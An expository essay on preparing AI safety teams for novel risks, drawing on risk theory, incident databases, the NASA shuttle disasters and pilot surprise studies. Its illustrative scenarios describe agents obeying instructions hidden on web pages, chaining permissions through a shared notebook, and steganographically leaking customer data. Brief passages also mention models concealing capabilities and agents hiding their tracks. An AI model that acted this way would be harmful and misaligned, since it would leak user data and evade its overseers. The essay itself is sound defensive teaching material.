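# How AI safety training and threat modelling should handle risks unlike past incidents

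## What makes a risk unlike past incidents

People learn AI safety, the work of preventing harm from AI systems, largely from accident reports, tests in which a system misbehaved, and earlier analysts' accounts of how a system could do damage. These sources may not be enough because the systems change. A developer has to train its safety team before it releases a new AI agent, which is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. The team can read every report on file, including those on the agent incidents of 2026, and still encounter an event that none of them describes.

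How much past incident reports help with a new event depends on how it differs from the incidents they describe. People use "unprecedented" for both a flood that rises a metre higher than the last one and a disease that no doctor has seen, but these pose different problems for whoever writes the training course.

### The basic terms

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or could easily have done so. For example, it is an incident if a company's agent obeys an instruction that somebody hid on a web page and emails a customer file to a stranger. If the company's mail filter happens to stop the message, the event is a near miss, but it still counts as an incident because only the filter prevented the harm.

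A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong, including who or what causes it, the steps involved and the resulting harm. For this agent, one threat model might be that an outsider plants text on a page, the agent takes the text for an order and, because it can open customer files and send mail, it sends a file outside the company. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, usually for cases with an adversary who means to do harm. The wider sense suits AI better because an agent can wipe a database without an adversary being involved.

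A risk model is a threat model with probabilities and sizes of harm attached, for example a 4% chance of such a leak this year and a $2 million loss if it happens. Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates of AI risk mostly stop at measuring what a model is capable of. Capability is an input to a risk model, but a high score on a hacking test doesn't measure how often hacking will follow or how much harm it will do.

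The four in a hundred would usually come from a base rate, which is how often an event of a given kind has happened among comparable cases. If 500 companies ran similar agents last year and 20 of them leaked files this way, the base rate is 4%. The 500 companies are the reference class, and choosing it is the hard part because the same data can give different base rates. If only 100 of the companies let the agent send mail unsupervised, and 15 of the 20 leaks happened at those companies, the base rate for a company that does the same is 15%.

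The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017) describes an offshore drilling installation that has had many small leaks but never a large one. Industry statistics suggest 2 large leaks per 100 installation-years, but an analyst who considers how well those statistics fit this installation may settle on 5. The difference comes from the analyst's judgement about how similar this installation is to the others, and counting more leaks would not remove that difference.

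### Four grades of novelty

An unfamiliar risk differs from recorded incidents in its mechanism, its scale or its combination of causes. These three kinds, plus the familiar risk that repeats a past incident, make four grades. The invented cases below show a leaked customer file at each grade.

1. A repeat of a known event. Another agent at another company reads another doctored page and mails out a file. The old report tells the team which permission to remove and which log to check.
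2. A known event at a new scale or speed. The doctored text sits in a popular software manual, and 40,000 copies of the agent read it within ten minutes. Every step is familiar. The response fails anyway, because the procedure relies on a person who reads an alert and cancels one agent's password.
3. A new combination of known causes. The agent that reads the page can't open files or send mail, so nobody worried about it. It does write to a shared notebook. A second agent treats the notebook as instructions, and it has the file access that the first one lacks. The team has a report on each of these weaknesses and none on the two together.
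4. A new mechanism. Customer details get out although no page carried an instruction and no agent sent a forbidden message. The agents publish routine summaries, and through training on one another's text they have come to encode customer details in their choice of words, which an outside model can decode. A team that searches its logs for hidden instructions finds nothing.

The last three grades match distinctions made by people who study other emergencies. LoBianco, in an article for Harvard Kennedy School's Center for Public Leadership, describes how Arnold Howitt and Herman "Dutch" Leonard separate routine emergencies, which may be very large but which responders know from experience, from crises that involve real novelty. The novelty can come from extreme scale (the Los Angeles fires of 2025), from an event without precedent (COVID-19), or from several emergencies at once (the Japanese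 earthquake and tsunami of 2011, which set off the Fukushima nuclear disaster). Kaplan, Leonard and Mikes (2020), in *The risks you can't foresee*, give companies a similar list: risks outside anyone's experience, several breakdowns at once, and events that are extremely fast and large.

The two lists disagree about their own examples, even though Leonard contributed to both. *Imagining Unimaginable Risks*, NC State's summary of the article for companies, puts both Fukushima and COVID-19 under enormous speed and size. The disagreement looks less like a mistake than a result of grading the same event from different positions. The 14-metre wave was a problem of scale for the engineer who designed the seawall, while the people who had to handle an earthquake, a flood and three meltdowns together faced a problem of combination. It is more useful for a team to ask which part of its preparation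 an event would defeat than to spend long deciding which grade the event belongs in.

Getting the grade badly wrong can do harm, though. According to LoBianco, people at first mistook COVID-19 for a more familiar kind of outbreak, and this error helped the disease spread. People make a related error about scale when they treat the worst event on record as the worst that can happen, which the essayist Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

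### Risk, uncertainty, and events that nobody has listed

Base rates work well for events that repeat. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight gave the classic account of when they stop working. He used "risk" for situations in which people know, by calculation or from statistics, how outcomes are distributed over a group of cases, and "uncertainty" for the rest. He separated the two because some situations are so nearly unique that nobody can form a group of similar cases to count.

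He illustrated it with three kinds of judgement. One can calculate the chances for a fair die without throwing it a hundred thousand times. Insurers can't calculate the chance of a house fire that way, so they count past fires. Champagne makers do the same with burst bottles, and because the share that bursts is steady, they treat the loss as a cost like wages. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can neither calculate the chances nor count past cases. He has an estimate and some sense of how good his estimates are.

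Knight did not think the line between counting and estimating was sharp. Any two things have something in common, so one can always form a class by accepting a looser resemblance. The team with the leaking agents might count software faults that struck every copy of a program at once, and learn something about the 40,000 simultaneous leaks. To cover the leak through word choice, it would have to widen the class to something like "new technologies that behaved strangely", and a base rate from that class would be almost useless.

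People disagree about what a probability is. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association treats it as a degree of belief, written P(A | K), meaning how likely the analyst thinks event A is, given background knowledge K. On that view, an analyst can assign a probability to a one-off event without a group of similar cases, and there is no correct value to discover. A coin toss and a terrorist attack might both get 0.5, but K is strong for the coin and may be very weak for the attack. Knight conceded more to this view than people tend to remember. He granted that businessmen express their opinions as odds, and that for someone facing a single case it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. The disagreement is mostly about how much to rely on such a number.

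Either way, somebody has to be able to say what A is. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from the point where nobody can. With the most advanced AI, they argue, the difficulty goes a step past Knight's: analysts lack probabilities for some events, and they also lack the list of events. They divide possible catastrophes into three sets. Some people have observed. Some people have imagined, although they have not happened; American insurers, for instance, have had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The remainder nobody has imagined, and the label for these is *solus Deus scit*, "God alone knows". (Knight had noticed this case too. "For completeness" he added occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement.)

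Nobody can give an example of an unimagined event, because describing it makes it an imagined one. In the scheme that Carpenter and colleagues propose, events move only out of the unimagined set and towards the observed one. They state that this assumes people forget nothing and record what they imagine in enough detail for others to use. Actual safety teams lose staff and mislay documents, so an event that a team once imagined can become unimagined again.

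Probability theory needs the list first because a probability measure spreads a total of 1 over a set of possible outcomes. If two events can't both happen, the chance of one or the other is the sum of their chances. Carpenter and colleagues, following the mathematician Patrick Billingsley, require that the events be disjoint and that someone be able to describe them. Suppose a team lists three ways to lose a file this year and adds their chances of 5%, 3% and 1% to get 9%. That total is too high if the first two ways overlap, and too low if there is a fourth way, which the team couldn't detect from the arithmetic.

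The obvious repair is a fourth line that reads "anything else". Formally this is fine. But the line contains no steps to examine and no similar cases to count, and it has no size of harm. The last gap matters as soon as anyone wants a risk model. Insurers often write total losses up to time *t* as

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

where N(t) is the number of events so far and Z_i is the loss from the i-th. To use the formula one needs to know how the losses Z are distributed once an event occurs, and for that, as Carpenter and colleagues put it, one must know something about what could go wrong. They add a caveat: some probability theorists, Bruno de Finetti among them, don't accept Billingsley's version of the axioms, which lets one add up infinitely many events. The simpler point survives this. Nobody can set odds on an event that nobody can state.

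The four grades measure how far a risk is from the incident record, while the three sets depend on whether anyone has described the event. Someone may have described a wholly new mechanism in detail, in which case a team can already rehearse for it. There may also be combinations of two ordinary, well-documented faults that no one has thought of.

### New to whom

In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, spoke of "known unknowns", things we know we don't know, and "unknown unknowns", things we don't know we don't know. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) consider his categories more fundamental than the "black swan", Taleb's term for a surprise with major consequences. Neither idea specifies who must be unaware or surprised. The Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG) points out that Taleb counts the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a black swan, while others call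 them a predictable surprise.

Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge and beliefs. It may be an unknown unknown, or an "unknown known", which other people know about but the person at risk does not. It may also be an event that the person at risk has thought of but judged too unlikely to worry about.

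A safety team's work depends on whom an event is new to. If it is new only to the company, the team can prepare by reading about what happened elsewhere. NC State reports that a risk officer at Swissgrid, the Swiss electricity company, follows disasters at other firms, such as the cyberattack on the shipping company Maersk, and gathers colleagues to plan for the same thing at Swissgrid. NC State also reports that the 2008 financial crisis was a black swan for most institutions that traded mortgage securities, but that a few investors and banks saw it coming.

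If an event is new to a whole profession, that profession's reports won't help, but another profession's knowledge may. The leak through word choice might be new to every AI engineer on a team but familiar to a specialist in secret writing. Only when an event is new to everyone does the team have to rely on imagination, or on defences that work without knowing the cause. If someone did think of the event and dismissed it, the team has to re-examine why.

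### Who needs the training

The developer's own safety staff build the threat models and risk models, so they must be able to revise them when something unexpected turns up. This is difficult in a well-run company, because, as *Novel Risks* (Kaplan and Leonard, 2020) warns, routine risk management can delude managers into thinking that they have dealt with the danger. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have a similar problem. Carpenter and colleagues observe that testers can only try the prompts they think of, and that a model might also conceal what it can do. Evaluators therefore need to design tests whose results could surprise them.

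Incident responders have less time, so they need to know the standard procedures by heart and notice quickly when those procedures don't fit. LoBianco reports that Howitt and Leonard want emergency leaders to be "ambidextrous", meaning able to rely on expertise and existing plans in a routine emergency and switch to improvising in a real crisis, taking advice from many sources and expecting some mistakes.

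Officials have to read other people's risk models. Touzet and colleagues sketch one arrangement in which developers do the modelling, independent experts audit it, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. A result below the limit covers only the scenarios in the model, so officials must be able to ask what the developer left out. In a crisis, officials must also coordinate people who don't normally work together. During the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, they had to coordinate about 50 federal agencies and the authorities of five states. The State Department was involved in case oil reached Cuba.

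Students wait the longest between taking the course and using it, and many of them will work on systems that nobody has built yet. They need to know the recorded incidents, but they also need practice breaking an incident into steps and working out which step would have to change before its lesson no longer applied.

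## What people learn from past incidents, and where it stops

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls that he started the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018 because AI companies kept repeating the same mistakes. He modelled it on aviation, and he gives that industry's habit of archiving and analysing its failures much of the credit for how safe flying has become.

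Before people who weren't there can learn from a failure, someone has to report it, investigate it, classify it in a database, draw a lesson from it and teach them that lesson. Each step loses information, including some that people would need to recognise the next failure when it looks different.

### Reporting and investigating

Public incident databases capture only a fraction of the harm that AI does. They over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or diffuse harms, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases built on media coverage lean towards large, English-speaking companies.

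When a mail filter stops an agent from leaking a customer file, no customer complains and no journalist hears about it. Mature high-risk industries routinely record such near misses, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. Failures before release are scarce in the record too. They made up 2% of incidents in an earlier edition of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify AIID entries. These gaps are a loss for anyone designing a course, because a near miss shows which defence worked.

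The company that runs the agent knows the most about the failure and has good reason not to write it down. Plaintiffs can demand its records in court, and a candid account of what went wrong would help their case. McGregor points to a trial in March 2026 in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits waiting on the result. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report incidents to the authorities, but only the gravest ones, and Mengesha and colleagues note that neither law requires anyone to publish the reports. The government may therefore hold a good account of an incident that teachers cannot read.

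Outside investigators mostly work from news stories. To find out why an agent mailed the file, they would need a log of its actions, the permissions it held at the time and a record of who approved them. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current agents may not preserve enough information for this. Database entries often lack detail too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups, where the AIID listed the cause as "distributional bias". Nobody can tell from that label whether the company chose bad training data, users provoked the bot, or an engineer left out a filter.

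Even an investigator with full access knows how the incident ended, and the effect of knowing is hard to correct for. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave students a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory 34% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who didn't know the outcome gave a Gurkha victory 21%, while those told that the Gurkhas had won gave it 38%. In a follow-up, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still couldn't set it aside.

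Like the informed students, people who write accident reports already know the outcome. They pick out the warning that turned out to matter and leave out the dozens of others from that week. A trainee who reads many such reports may come to expect real warnings to stand out.

### What the databases hold in 2026

The AIID's incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. Because many articles can cover one incident, the database holds several times as many reports, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, May 2026). Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review each one.

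An incident database reflects its editors' interests and limited time. Atherton (2026), the lead editor's account in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July. At least 15 concern Kosovo, judging by their titles, because he noticed faked videos around its election and worked backwards through the local press. Only 11 fall in his group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Atherton warns against reading these counts as frequencies. Doing so would suggest that Kosovan politics is a bigger problem than AI agents. The database also lags behind events. The batch includes a Google alert system's underestimate of the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey, while several agent incidents from late July 2026 missed the cutoff.

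The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026, roughly eleven times as many as the AIID. The difference comes largely from method. Software groups news articles into events, and a model labels them. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, also counts "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm, and the software applies this definition broadly. It classified a speech by China's minister of state security and a warning from the UN's human rights chief as hazards. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development on 12 September, the monitor listed two hazards under two headlines. Yet a single entry, located in Israel and dated 14 September, covers several break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. The total is therefore close to meaningless as a measure of danger.

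The MIT tracker re-sorts the AIID's incidents rather than collecting its own, so any gap in the AIID is also a gap in the tracker. There are about 1,600 of these incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The tracker tries to add consistent coding. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated the same 10 incidents by severity of harm and by risk level under the EU's AI Act. Their agreement was 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on risk level, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The sample was tiny, and the incident reports were incomplete. The best language model, after its instructions were revised, agreed with the experts' final verdicts at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, although that is a low standard for severity.

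Suppose the coding were perfect. The counts would still mix three quantities, which Mengesha and colleagues want analysts to separate. In simplified form:

$$\text{recorded incidents} \approx \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per use} \times \text{share reported}$$

If a company's agents do three times as much work and the number of recorded leaks triples, the agents may be as safe as before. If journalists also reported a smaller share of leaks that year, the agents got worse. A single database entry can also cover many harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but those twelve covered between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because a few entries summarised harm to many users.

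Other fields have these problems too. Carpenter and colleagues point out that medicine took more than a century to build the vocabulary and reporting systems that make drug side effects countable. But a doctor who records liver damage in 2026 is recording the same thing as a doctor in 1990, while AI's categories become outdated faster. Sidhu and colleagues observe that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a scheme based on the methods used before the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

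### From a record to a usable lesson

Inside a company, the lesson from an incident usually becomes a rule. McGregor recommends that in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This is sensible advice, but an engineer may then receive the rule "agents must not send email outside the company" without learning about the incident that led to it. When the agent later gains the ability to post to a shared calendar, the engineer can't tell whether the reason for the rule applies there too.

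A team can instead search the databases for incidents involving systems like its own. It will probably search by the name of the model or vendor, which *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) calls the least reliable method. A popular model has incidents from dozens of unrelated uses, while the most relevant incident may involve a different model. The paper describes software that compares intended uses, so that a team building a coding assistant can find incidents that another coding assistant caused. Incident reports seldom state what a system was for, so the software relies on a language model's guess. The databases also contain only recorded incidents, so finding no match doesn't show that there's no risk.

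People searching their own memories make much the same mistake. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) used a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would do nothing. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so they meet at the tumour. About one person in ten finds this solution unaided.

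In one experiment, Gick and Holyoak had people memorise three stories, supposedly as a test of memory, and then try the tumour puzzle. In one story, a general wants to attack a fortress, but the roads to it are mined and will blow up under a whole army, so he sends small groups down many roads to arrive together. The other two stories were irrelevant. Of the people who got a hint that one of the stories might help, 92% solved the puzzle, compared with 20% of those who got no hint. The groups were small, around a dozen people each, but the gap is large. Most people without the hint didn't notice that a story they had memorised minutes earlier could give them the answer.

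A course unintentionally hints at which lesson applies to each exercise. Students in the week on hidden instructions know that the exercise will be about hidden instructions, but at work nobody tells them what kind of problem to expect.

Having students compare cases is a partial remedy. *Learning and Transfer* (Dedre Gentner, Jeffrey Loewenstein and Leigh Thompson, 2003) reports three experiments with people new to negotiation. Those who compared two cases that used the same strategy did better than people who had no cases, and much better than people who studied the same two cases one at a time. The more help people got with the comparison, the more often they used the strategy in a live negotiation. In an earlier experiment (1999), the same researchers found that management students who compared cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy as students who read them separately.

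For AI safety, this suggests teaching the case of the agent that mailed the file alongside one involving unrelated technology, such as a bank clerk who paid out on a forged letter. In both cases, someone or something took an order as genuine because of where it appeared. A student who has put that similarity into words has a better chance of spotting the same mistake when a second agent treats the shared notebook as instructions.

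But the live negotiations called for the same strategy that the cases contained. People learned to recognise an old principle in a new setting, which helps with repeats, changes of scale and some new combinations of known causes. Nobody in these experiments faced a problem whose principle was missing from every case, so they provide very little evidence about whether this learning helps with a new mechanism.

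### Challenger and Columbia

The best argument for teaching accident history is that organisational causes recur even when technical causes differ. An AI team will never deal with a rubber seal on a rocket, but it will have a deadline, a manager who wants evidence, and an odd reading that has proved harmless nine times before. If the argument is right, studying old accidents is good preparation for working with new technology.

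NASA's two shuttle disasters make a reasonable test, because the machinery failed in different ways. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew, when hot gas burned through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, and the designers had expected that gas would never damage them, but it did, beginning with a flight in 1981. The shuttle came home, engineers studied the damage and judged that there was a margin of safety, and the next time it happened, it looked like something they already understood.

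In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) named this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept what they would once have treated as a warning, through small steps that are each reasonable on their own. Her account is worrying because she found that managers mostly followed the rules, contrary to the popular story that they broke them to keep to a schedule. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters argued that the cold would stiffen the seals. They couldn't prove it to NASA's satisfaction, and their own managers overruled them.

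*Columbia* was lost in February 2003, again with seven crew. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing, which let hot gas in during re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off in more than 80% of the 79 missions for which it had pictures, although the design didn't allow for any foam loss. NASA had come to treat foam as a maintenance problem. During the flight, engineers tried to get photographs of the wing, and managers turned them down. As with *Challenger*, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe. The board gave these organisational causes as much weight as the foam and concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional failures behind *Challenger*.

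So the argument is partly right, because the organisational cause did recur and someone who knew the O-ring story well could have recognised it in the foam problem.

NASA knew the O-ring story and had more reason to study it than any other organisation. The technical lesson stuck, as NASA redesigned the joint and never lost another shuttle that way. The organisational lesson didn't stick, though it is supposedly the part that carries over to other failures. Perhaps organisational causes recur partly because knowing about them does little to remove them. A course that teaches people to notice when a warning is becoming routine can't give a junior engineer the authority to stop a launch.

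There are also reasons to discount the match between the two disasters. Vaughan helped write the board's report, so it isn't independent confirmation of her theory. And boards don't investigate organisations that got used to a harmless anomaly, so we can't tell how often normalised deviance leads to disaster, only that it tends to precede disasters. The theory is probably most useful as a reminder to ask, when an oddity recurs, what the team would have said about it the first time.

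### What no record can contain

Taleb named the Lucretius problem in *Antifragile* (2012) after the Roman poet, who wrote that a fool believes the tallest mountain he has seen is the tallest there is. Every worst event on record exceeded the previous worst when it happened. People who plan for a repeat of the current worst event assume that nothing worse will happen.

A little arithmetic shows how weak a guide the record is. Suppose the worst incident of each year is an independent draw from a distribution that never changes, with no ties. After *n* years on file, look ahead another *m* years. Any of the *n* + *m* years is equally likely to contain the worst incident of them all, so the chance that the record falls is

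$$P(\text{new worst within } m \text{ years}) = \frac{m}{n+m}$$

With eight years of AI incidents on file, the formula gives a one-in-nine chance that next year will bring an incident worse than any so far, and an even chance that one will occur in the next eight years. These odds are optimistic because companies keep giving agents more abilities and access, which presumably shifts the distribution towards larger harms. The formula also doesn't estimate how much worse the new record will be. Carpenter and colleagues similarly point out that an estimate based only on observed losses leaves out every kind of loss that hasn't occurred yet, including those that analysts have already described in detail.

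Incidents are also recorded only if someone survives to record them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2010) applies this point to human extinction. Observers cannot find in their own past a catastrophe that would have wiped them out, so a clean history is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Records of AI incidents can have similar gaps on a smaller scale. A firm's logs may be lost when it collapses, and if an agent ever hides its tracks successfully, no one files a report. The recorded cases of concealment are therefore all failed attempts, and a trainee who studies them learns what clumsy concealment looks like.

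The incidents that get recorded shape what people learn. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, systems that generate video, voices or images account for around half of reported incidents. A teacher who chose cases in proportion would spend about half the course on deepfakes. That might suit a bank's fraud department, but it would mostly teach the wrong details to a team about to release an agent with access to customer files.

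### What AI safety courses teach now

Given all this, one might expect AI safety courses to be full of old accidents. They aren't, or at least not the prominent ones.

The Center for AI Safety offers a course based on Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024). The book uses accidents such as Challenger and Chernobyl mainly to explain how organisations fail. Its chapter on safety engineering covers models of how accidents happen and Taleb's black swans. Much of the rest is about machine learning, ethics, collective action and governance, and its account of catastrophic AI risk rests mainly on arguments about what could happen.

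BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people to work on AI risk, goes further. In *Why we run our AI safety courses*, Jones (2024) says its two main courses, on alignment and governance, focus on catastrophes, by which he means something comparable to more than a billion deaths. Discrimination, scams and disinformation matter too, he writes, but more people already work on them and society can usually recover from them. No incident database contains an event as large as the ones he describes. BlueDot's students are therefore fairly unlikely to assume that the worst past incident is the worst possible one (the Lucretius problem), but they rely on the people who wrote the threat models having imagined the right risks.

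*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026), in the AAAI 2026 conference proceedings, surveys course syllabuses from Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, among others, without claiming to be exhaustive. The university courses tend to teach how the models work, then safety concepts such as robustness and alignment, then how to test for failures. Some have students attack a model or replicate a published paper. Courses in Japan lean towards ethics and less often include exercises such as writing up an incident afterwards. The University of York's *Safe AI and Autonomous Systems Training* is for working engineers and regulators, and concentrates on how to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe.

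Past accidents are a fairly small part of what these courses teach, although nobody seems to have measured the share. The courses teach much more about past failure modes. In the seven-week course that Tan and colleagues run, each group picks a concrete failure for its midterm, such as a model that confidently states falsehoods, and sketches how to test for it. This gives students good practice in testing for kinds of failure that are already known.

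There appears to be no published measurement, for any AI safety course, of how students perform on unfamiliar problems. Tan and colleagues are candid about their evidence, a voluntary questionnaire that 19 of their 35 students answered. Of those, 84% felt they had at least somewhat achieved the goal for ethics and safety reasoning, and two people felt they hadn't achieved it at all. The students took no test before and after the course, and nobody graded their final reports blind. One group did turn its project into a workshop paper at a major machine-learning conference, which is an impressive result but only a single case.

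The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers would give trained and untrained people a problem the course never covered, without telling them which lesson applies. A grader who doesn't know who took the course would then score the answers. Most of this design comes from Gick and Holyoak's work in 1980, and aviation researchers have already run similar tests on airline pilots in simulators.

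## Training people to respond to the unexpected

Airline pilots suit this kind of test because they rehearse emergencies in simulators throughout their careers, and researchers can let them crash there without hurting anyone. The studies below are small, with 18 to 40 pilots each, and none involves AI, but they are directly relevant to whether people who have rehearsed known emergencies can handle different ones.

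### A familiar emergency without warning

NASA research psychologist Steve Casner and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams (2013) tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots on three emergencies that airlines train pilots for. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* lists these as a stall (the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle), wind shear (a sudden change of wind) close to the ground, and an engine failure during take-off.

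*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 pilots tested responded correctly to emergencies that occurred as they do in training. When the same emergencies occurred in unfamiliar ways, the pilots took longer to respond and often struggled or made critical errors.

Geven's explanation is that ordinary drills don't give pilots practice at recognising a failure. If they know that an engine is about to fail, for example, they don't have to work out that it has failed. Students get the same unintended hint when the timetable lists hidden instructions as the week's topic.

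In Casner's study, though, the emergencies were unexpected and the circumstances differed from those in training, so either could explain the pilots' errors. The team also didn't report checking whether the pilots were surprised. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) kept the emergency the same and varied only whether pilots expected it. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from eight dangerous situations, four of them stalls, and repeated the last one until they got it right. Each pilot then faced one further stall twice, once with a warning and once without, and the order varied between pilots.

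To make the stall a real surprise, the researchers falsely told the pilots that the next part of the session was about illusions of movement. Just before the stall, they asked the pilots to look down at a scale beside the throttles and rate how sick they felt. The pilots followed the recovery procedure less well when the stall surprised them, although they had practised it earlier in the same session. Some of that difference may come from looking away from the instruments just before the stall, but this is only a mild objection because real surprises tend to involve distraction too.

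### Practising with varied, unannounced failures

The same group then tested whether a different kind of practice would help, in an experiment that it published in 2018. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which handled quite differently from the jets they flew at work. Each pilot made 14 short practice runs, about 30 minutes of flying in total, and dealt with three problems: an engine failure on take-off, an engine failure on approach, and a rudder stuck to one side. (The rudder is the hinged surface on the tail that swings the nose left or right.)

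Ten of the pilots had predictable practice. Before each new problem, the researchers told them what would fail and how to respond, and the pilots then repeated the run. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. The researchers kept switching between the three problems and varied the wind, the timing and the side that failed. They explained each problem only after the pilot had tried to deal with it once.

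During practice, the second method looked worse because pilots in the varied group generally took longer to name what had failed. An instructor who judged the methods by how smoothly the drills went would have picked the wrong one.

In the main test, every pilot took off from an unfamiliar airport in a crosswind. The right engine slowly lost power until it produced 40% of its thrust, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised with each kind of failure but never with both together, and nobody had taught them how to land in that condition. When one engine is weak, the stronger one turns the aircraft towards the weak side. The pilot holds it straight with control surfaces that become less effective as the aircraft slows down. Below about 80 knots, these surfaces can no longer counteract the stronger engine at high power. A pilot could keep control by landing faster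 than usual, coming in steeply with little throttle, or reducing power on the stronger engine.

Nine of the ten pilots in the varied group landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the predictable group. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four came down somewhere else and four lost control in the air. Three pilots in that group reacted to the loss of control by adding power, which made it worse. At 80 knots, the working engine was at an average of 19% of full throttle in the varied group and 56% in the predictable group.

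This emergency combined known causes in a new way. The pilots who coped had no ready-made answer, but they seem to have understood how thrust, speed and control depend on one another.

Just before this test, all 20 pilots had faced a surprise unrelated to their practice. From take-off, the airspeed indicator fell another knot behind the true speed every second. Pilots could discover the fault by comparing the reading with the aircraft's angle, climb and speed over the ground. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the predictable group took 136, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two groups also gave similar ratings of how surprised they were and how well they understood the problem.

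This second result matters more than the landings for designing a course on unfamiliar risks. The varied group showed no clear advantage with the faulty indicator, so the benefit of varied practice probably came from understanding the particular principles the pilots had practised, rather than from getting better at handling surprises in general. A course on hidden instructions and shared notebooks might therefore prepare responders for a new combination of the two without helping them with a leak through word choice.

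The indicator test, which the researchers included to check that the groups were otherwise alike, is a weak test of general ability. They had usable times for nine pilots in each group. Based on the published averages, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of varied practice runs from 15 seconds slower to 50 seconds faster. A 50-second improvement would matter, and a study this small could easily fail to detect it. Half an hour is also very little time to build a general skill.

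The study also didn't measure what the pilots would remember in six months, because they took the tests straight after practising. The researchers made several changes to the practice at once, so nobody can tell whether the missing announcements, the changing details or the mixed order had the most effect.

### How varied practice could work

Landman's group explains these results with the idea of a frame, a mental structure that ties together related knowledge and procedures. A person's frame determines what they look at and how they interpret it. A pilot who expects an experiment on illusions may at first treat a strange sensation as an illusion. When the instruments don't fit that explanation, the pilot has to switch to another frame, a process the group calls reframing. Reframing takes effort, stress makes it harder, and people sometimes settle on a new frame that is also wrong.

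Unannounced engine failures make pilots find the right frame themselves each time, which they don't have to do when told that the left engine will fail in 20 seconds. Varying the wind and the failed side also teaches them which details don't matter, much as comparing two cases did for the negotiation students.

This account is plausible, but the experiment measured the pilots' throttle use and landings and could not observe their frames. Another possible explanation is that three pilots in the varied group had briefly lost control during practice and so had already experienced the danger. The difference in successful landings remained statistically significant when those three were excluded.

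Ideally, training would produce what the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki (1986) called adaptive expertise, which they distinguished from routine expertise. Routine experts are fast and accurate as long as conditions stay the same. Adaptive experts also know why their procedures work, so they can change them or invent new ones when conditions change. Hatano and Inagaki thought people were more likely to become adaptive experts if their work varied, if they could experiment without serious consequences for mistakes, and if the people around them valued understanding as well as results. A simulator provides the first two conditions, but the third depends on whether the instructor asks why a response worked or only records whether it did.

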